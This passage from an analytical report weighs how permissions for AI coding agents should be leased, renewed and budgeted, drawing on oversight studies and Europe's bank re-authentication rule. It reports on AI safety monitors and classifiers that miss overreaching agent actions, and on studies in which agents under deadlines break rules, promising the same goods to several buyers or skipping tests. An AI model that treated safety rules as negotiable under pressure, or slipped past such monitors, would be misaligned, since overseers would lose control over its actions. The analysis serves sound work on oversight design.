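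Past approvals alone should not determine the rule for automatic renewal. Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated approvals, such as for messages to the same person, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A rule based on such approvals could keep renewing permissions that the reviewer should have refused.

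### Letting a classifier renew

A classifier could renew a grant at any hour, and the one in Anthropic's experiment did not get worse as a session went on. Anthropic also compared real coding sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap.

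The classifier did worse on real mistakes than on the planted commands. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In some of these cases, an employee had caught the mistake and refused the action. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

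In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request), for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This weakness is serious for renewals, which have to establish whether the owner still wants the agent to have its permissions. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's arguments can't sway it towards approval. It would therefore have had no information about the sales team's demonstration on the "test" server.

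Results also vary between models. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether automated checkers respect what a user has authorised. In one part of the test, one model judged both cases correctly in four of 24 pairs, while another did so in 23. An owner would have to test the model that renews the grants and retest it after every update. Reading a whole record is harder still, and the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested often missed the right evidence.

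Checks on recorded facts avoid some of these problems. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's instructions, without extra calls to a language model. It detected 89% of 120 violations. For one agent, letting the monitor block actions cut harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. With incomplete records, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Software that renews a grant based on a log should therefore refuse when part of the log is missing.

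### Keeping a person responsible

The best practical reason to involve an engineer is that she may know things no log contains, such as a colleague's plans for a server or a change in the company's priorities. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so a second look at the same text added very little. Human review is worthwhile if the reviewer has other information or time to look for it.

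Accountability is a separate reason. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. A classifier can provide oversight, but for governance the company needs a named person who decided what the agent may do and can change that decision.

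That person does not have to make every renewal herself. She can set rules for when software may renew a grant, how much it can renew and the date after which it must stop, and answer for how those rules work. Requiring her to approve eighty renewals a day would record her as approving decisions she had no time to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its comparison was also with typical users clicking through prompts, not with someone who had set aside time for a review.

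For the maintenance agent, it is sensible to let software renew read access on Mondays and Thursdays if the log is complete and shows no refused attempts to open passwords or customer records. These renewals stop when the two-week job ends, whatever the log shows. The engineer remains responsible for renewing permission to change code, send messages and run cloud operations. A classifier checks the record before each of her reviews and can suspend a permission, but only she or her deputy can renew it.

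## What limits and pauses cost the agent's work

A review that takes eight minutes can stop an agent for fifteen hours if the request arrives at six in the evening and nobody reads it until nine the next morning. How much a lease disrupts the agent's work therefore depends mostly on how soon somebody answers. Budgets and deadlines can also change how the agent works, and people who tire of the interruptions may switch the control off.

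### How much time an agent spends waiting

Suppose an agent works for a period T, stops when its lease expires, and waits a time W for an answer. Each cycle lasts T + W, so

idle share = W/(T + W)

With a four-hour period and a 45-minute wait, the agent is idle for 45 minutes in every 285, or about 16% of the time.

| Period | 10-minute wait | 45-minute wait | 3-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14% | 43% | 75% |
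| 4 hours | 4% | 16% | 43% |
| 1 day | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 3 days | under 1% | 1% | 4% |

Time the agent spends waiting also makes each review more expensive, which lengthens the best re-authorisation period. In the earlier example, the best period was 5.5 hours when a review cost $30. If an hour of the agent's work is worth $40, a 45-minute wait adds another $30 to each review, and the best period rises to about 7.7 hours.

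The agent may also need time to work out where it left off. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) tested agents that worked from a shortened record of their earlier work. In one set of runs with a DeepSeek model, completion fell from 83% with the full record to 66% with a record a tenth as long. The agents with shortened records also made many extra tool calls to recover lost information. A pause doesn't have to shorten the record, but if the owner clears the agent's context at each renewal to remove any hostile text, the agent may have the same problems. If recovery takes 15 minutes, the loss in a four-hour cycle rises from 16% to 20%.

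### Asking early and stopping less

An agent that requests renewal 45 minutes before its lease expires loses no time if the answer takes 45 minutes. If half the answers take 15 minutes and half take 75, the average is still 45, but the agent waits half an hour for each slow one after its lease expires, which leaves it idle about 6% of the time. Requesting renewal 75 minutes early would remove the wait, but the reviewer would not see the last 75 minutes of work, and a mistake made then would continue until the next review. The maintenance agent avoids this problem because it has read-only access during the last hour of its lease.

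An agent spends more time waiting if its leases expire at different times. Suppose it needs all four of its tool categories to make progress, and each has its own four-hour lease that runs only while the agent works. With separate expiry times, the agent waits 45 minutes four times for every four hours of work, and is idle for 43% of the time. If the leases expire together, it waits only once, and the idle share is again 16%. An owner with many agents should therefore align the leases within each agent, even while staggering them between agents.

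The agent can also keep reading and drafting while it waits. If that makes up 60% of its work, the loss falls from 16% to about 6%. Holding back only irreversible actions would affect very few calls. Anthropic used a model to classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But one blocked call can still hold up everything after it. If the maintenance agent can't stop the old database server, it can't do anything useful towards moving the database, even if it can keep reading.

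### Overnight work

Suppose the engineer answers requests from 9:00 to 17:00 and renews a four-hour lease at 9:00. The agent works until 13:00, waits 45 minutes for renewal, works until 17:45, and then waits until the next morning. It is idle for 16 hours out of 24. An early renewal request helps only if it arrives while she is working.

Many owners want agents to work overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A four-hour lease would have stopped it at 2 a.m.

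The engineer could instead issue a 16-hour lease at 17:00. The rolling budget limits the added risk, because the agent can use no more than five cloud points in any 24 hours and could use all five in a four-hour lease. But with the longer lease, a continuing fault, such as a stopped server, can last until morning.

It is sensible for leases to let code experiments run overnight and hold messages and production changes for the day. Customer stories that Anthropic published to promote its product describe this division, though they don't show how common it is. Nuro's agents work overnight to improve a measured score, and people review the resulting code in the morning. A Nuro engineer also reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production systems, and a manager at Garner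 Health stops his agent from messaging people without approval.

### What people do about interruptions

Users who dislike permission prompts often remove them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode, which skips permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules covered an interpreter such as Python, so in practice they gave the agent standing permission to run code.

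The 62% combines people who turned off every check with people who waived one kind of prompt, and it doesn't include their reasons. It also covers prompts for single actions, which are far more frequent than renewals. Still, an owner who sets very short leases risks people turning off or waiving renewals too. Users can't switch off an enforcement point they don't control, but whoever sets the budgets can raise them until the complaints stop.

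Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

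That reading is plausible, but the study did not assign users to different levels of experience. Users who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and users have more to interrupt when the agent no longer stops for approval. The interruptions were also not all about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, which limits its use for supervising an agent that works through the night.

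Agents stop for other reasons too. In the same study, 12% of the stops Claude Code initiated were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. If one of these stops falls close to a renewal, the engineer can handle both at once.

### Does the extra running time produce more?

Anthropic says that users at Team and Enterprise customers that replaced manual approval with auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The company compared adopters rather than running an experiment, and developers who were already busier, or whose work was easier to automate, may have adopted auto mode sooner. Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, but removing prompts would reduce interruptions even if Claude Code produced nothing extra.

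More pull requests may not mean more finished software either. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews a study of over 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who estimated that autonomous coding agents increased commits (saved code changes) by 180% but releases by only 30%. It also cites Google's estimate that an author spends about an hour getting an average change through review. At that rate, someone would spend three hours of the morning getting the Nuro agent's three overnight pull requests through review.

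Pausing an agent therefore delays less work when people are already struggling to review its output. If the maintenance agent can write twenty pull requests a day but its colleagues can merge only ten, an overnight stop that halves its output doesn't delay any merges. Pausing cloud repairs does more harm, because people can't use a server while it is down.

### Does an agent economise when it can see its budget?

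No published experiment appears to have kept an agent under a rolling authority budget for days and recorded how its behaviour changed. The closest experiments limit searches, compute or negotiation time, usually in short tasks.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set separate limits on how many searches web-research agents could run and how many pages they could open. The researchers also showed some agents how many calls they had used and how many remained after every tool response. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard research questions.

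| Limit for each tool | Agent sees its budget | Correct answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |

With a limit of 10 and a visible budget, the agent performed about as well as with a limit of 100 and no budget display, and cost 31% less. The saving came from the lower limit. When both had a limit of 10, the agent that could see its budget used more calls and cost more than the one that could not. With a limit of 100, seeing the budget raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%, a small gain given that results varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

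The display included an instruction to make the best use of remaining resources, which is good advice for web searches but would be bad advice for deletions. Designers of budgets for employees worried that people would spend whatever was left, and an agent that takes more actions just because it has five unused cloud points has the same fault.

A larger budget can also lead to more spending without better choices. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), agents could answer questions with cheap lookups or pay for "deep research". One set of 115 tasks required deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used it with a budget of 202, used it once with 370, and used it three times with 644, although the two larger budgets could have covered the full cost. On 72 other tasks, where cheap lookups were enough, Gemini paid for deep research in 1.4% of cases with its two smaller budgets and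 in 19.4% with the largest.

Telling an agent to stop sensibly is also less effective than enforcing a stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents that knew their budget tended to stop when it ran out rather than when their searches stopped being useful. Every model did worse when it decided for itself when to stop than when outside software enforced the stopping rule, although several of the models were small.

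These results support a budget sized to the job, without a generous margin. It is reasonable to show the agent how much reading it has left, since extra reading does little harm. For cloud operations, it may be better to show the price of a proposed action without encouraging the agent to spend the rest of its budget.

### Can an agent tell that it will need more?

An agent can request renewal early only if something prompts it to. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict what they will need. They recorded agents working on puzzles, web research, software repairs and warehouse management, then replayed each run one step at a time. At each step, the model that had produced the run had to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible.

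All five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, in all four kinds of task. In runs that failed, they mostly predicted success even after using 60% of the budget, and warned of failure only in the last 20%. If that pattern held for a four-hour lease, the warning would come at most 48 minutes before expiry, barely enough for a 45-minute wait. The enforcement point should therefore send the renewal request at a set time instead of waiting for the agent to ask.

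A late warning still has some value. Stopping a run when the model declared it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. This also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Other models act too soon. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) examined models that can compact their context by replacing older material with something shorter. Without an instruction to wait until the context was 85% full, one of Anthropic's Opus models typically first compacted at 16%, and Kimi at 29%. *Lost in Context* (2026) found that when a model's written reasoning expressed concern about running out of room, its answers to puzzles were shorter and more often wrong. Hard puzzles could cause both the concern and the mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the limit was responsible. But it is a reason to check whether an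 agent near the end of its budget skips tests or leaves repairs unfinished.

### Deadlines and shortcuts

A notice that a lease will soon expire might lead an agent to finish cleanly or to rush. *BazaarBench* (2026) placed agents in simulated marketplaces where they bought and sold goods for their users. The five tested models made 1,457 deals under the original instructions and 1,921 when sales targets and deadlines were added. They also tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer 107 times, up from 71, and these attempts increased for every model.

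Part of that increase reflects more trading. The rate of attempts per deal rose from 4.9% to 5.6%. The experiment introduced targets and deadlines together, so it can't separate their effects. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) offers the general explanation that agents under pressure to complete a task begin to treat safety rules as negotiable.

Agents can also respond too little to a deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents often failed to agree in time when they were told the time limit only once. The same model reached agreement when the limit was a number of turns. A reminder at every turn to act with urgency produced more deals than a numerical countdown. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that agents in earlier tests kept failing even when they could see the time.

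A repeated urgent message seems to be the best way to make an agent meet a deadline, but urgency combined with targets may also lead it to break more rules. For the maintenance agent, a neutral notice that no new job may start after 9:00 is safer than a demand to finish by noon, because the enforcement point can refuse late jobs whatever the agent does. *PropensityBench* (2025) could help test this, since it varies the pressure over eleven levels, from no deadline through "minutes remaining" to a deadline that has already passed.

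### Europe's 90-day rule for bank data

Banking has already used forced renewal on a large scale. European law requires strong customer authentication, a login check with two separate proofs of identity, each time a customer or an app opens an account online. Some apps show a customer's accounts at several banks in one place. A check at every visit would have made these apps unworkable, so regulators created an exemption. From September 2019, a bank could let an app read balances and recent transactions if the customer passed the check at first access and at least every 90 days afterwards.

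Banks did not have to use the exemption. According to the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022), some asked customers to authenticate again every 90 days, some more often, and some at every access. A customer with accounts at four banks had to pass about 16 checks a year, often on different dates, even if each bank asked only every 90 days. Accounting services that fetched data while the customer was away could not work with banks that asked every time. An agent running overnight has the same problem if someone must approve every action.

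The EBA doubled the period to 180 days and required banks to apply the exemption to apps. A bank could still demand a check at any time if it had documented reasons to suspect fraud. Some respondents wanted a year or longer, and others wanted no renewal, but the EBA could not abolish a requirement set by the underlying directive. It justified 180 days as a balance between security, innovation and competition rather than by calculating risk.

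Britain went further in November 2021. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *PS21/19* (2021), customers no longer had to pass their bank's check every 90 days and instead had to confirm to the app that they still consented. Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* describes the new step as a simple choice of "yes" or "no". Banks did not have to adopt the exemption, but Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS* notes that the regulator reserved the option of making it compulsory.

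The best-known figure for lost users is that open banking apps lost 20% to 40% of their customers when re-authentication was required at 90 days. According to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*, the regulator was relaying a report from one trade association. In its *Regulator Assessment* (2021), the FCA acknowledged that it knew of no data it could use to predict how far losses would fall. It estimated one-off IT and project costs of about £3.3 million for changing the 90-day rule but did not quantify the benefits.

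If the same share of customers left at every renewal, between 13% and 41% would remain after four renewals in a year. With two renewals, 36% to 64% would remain. Some of those who left had probably stopped using the app, in which case the expiry ended access they no longer needed. The figure doesn't separate people who no longer wanted the service from people who gave up on the login.

The comparison with agents is loose in several ways. These apps could only read data, so a missed renewal left no payment or deletion half done. The bank's check established who the customer was, while an agent's reviewer has to judge what the agent has done and whether it should continue. A bank customer who ignored a renewal lost the service, which at least ended the permission, whereas Claude Code users who chose bypass mode removed the checks while the agent kept its access.

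Britain's solution partly applies to agents. It removed a repeated identity check, but users still had to decide whether to consent. An agent's owner can similarly make renewal quick without making it automatic. The weakness of Britain's approach is that the app asking for consent benefits if the user agrees. For the same reason, an agent should not write its own renewal form.

### Two weeks under three arrangements

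The engineer can now compare approval of every action, a standing grant and the rolling budget for the whole of the maintenance agent's job. The comparison is hypothetical and rests on these assumptions:

- The job runs for 336 hours, from noon on a Monday to noon on the Monday two weeks later. The engineer is at work for 80 of them.
- The agent makes 1,000 tool calls in 24 hours of uninterrupted work, or one every 86 seconds.
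- When she must approve every call, she answers in one minute during working hours and not at all outside them.
- Under the standing grant, nobody intervenes.
- Under the rolling budget, she carries out the nine reviews already scheduled and always answers by noon. The agent can only read during the hour before each one. It never runs out of budget, so no other waits occur.
- Exposure counts only permanent server deletions. Under the rolling budget, each one uses a full day's allowance of five cloud points.

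When every call needs approval, the agent works for 86 seconds and then waits for 60, so it is idle for 41% of the working day. It is also idle every night and weekend. It completes about 1,970 calls instead of 14,000.

| | Approval of every action | Standing grant | Rolling budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions for the engineer | about 1,970 | 0 | 9 |
| Hours fully idle | about 289 | 0 | 0 |
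| Hours of restricted work | 0 | 0 | 9 of reading only, and 96 at weekends without messages or cloud operations |
| Most deletions before her next decision | 0 | every server its credentials reach | 1 |
| Most deletions in two weeks if she approves everything | about 1,970 | every server its credentials reach | 10 |

Approving every action limits exposure the most only if she reads the requests. She would get nearly 200 each working day, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught very little after about a quarter of that number. Letting the agent take read-only actions without approval would make this option much more practical. On the busiest day in its review sheet, the agent changed code, sent messages or ran cloud operations 14 times. Even at that rate, she would get fewer than 200 requests in two weeks, though about three quarters of them would arrive outside her working hours if the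 agent worked evenly around the clock.

The rolling budget's figures depend on prompt reviews. If the reviewer answered 45 minutes late each time, the nine hours in which the agent can only read would become almost 16. The largest loss is the 96 weekend hours, when the agent cannot repair a server or warn a supplier. A Friday lease that lasted until Monday would let it work through the weekend, but it could then permanently delete three servers before anyone reviewed its work.
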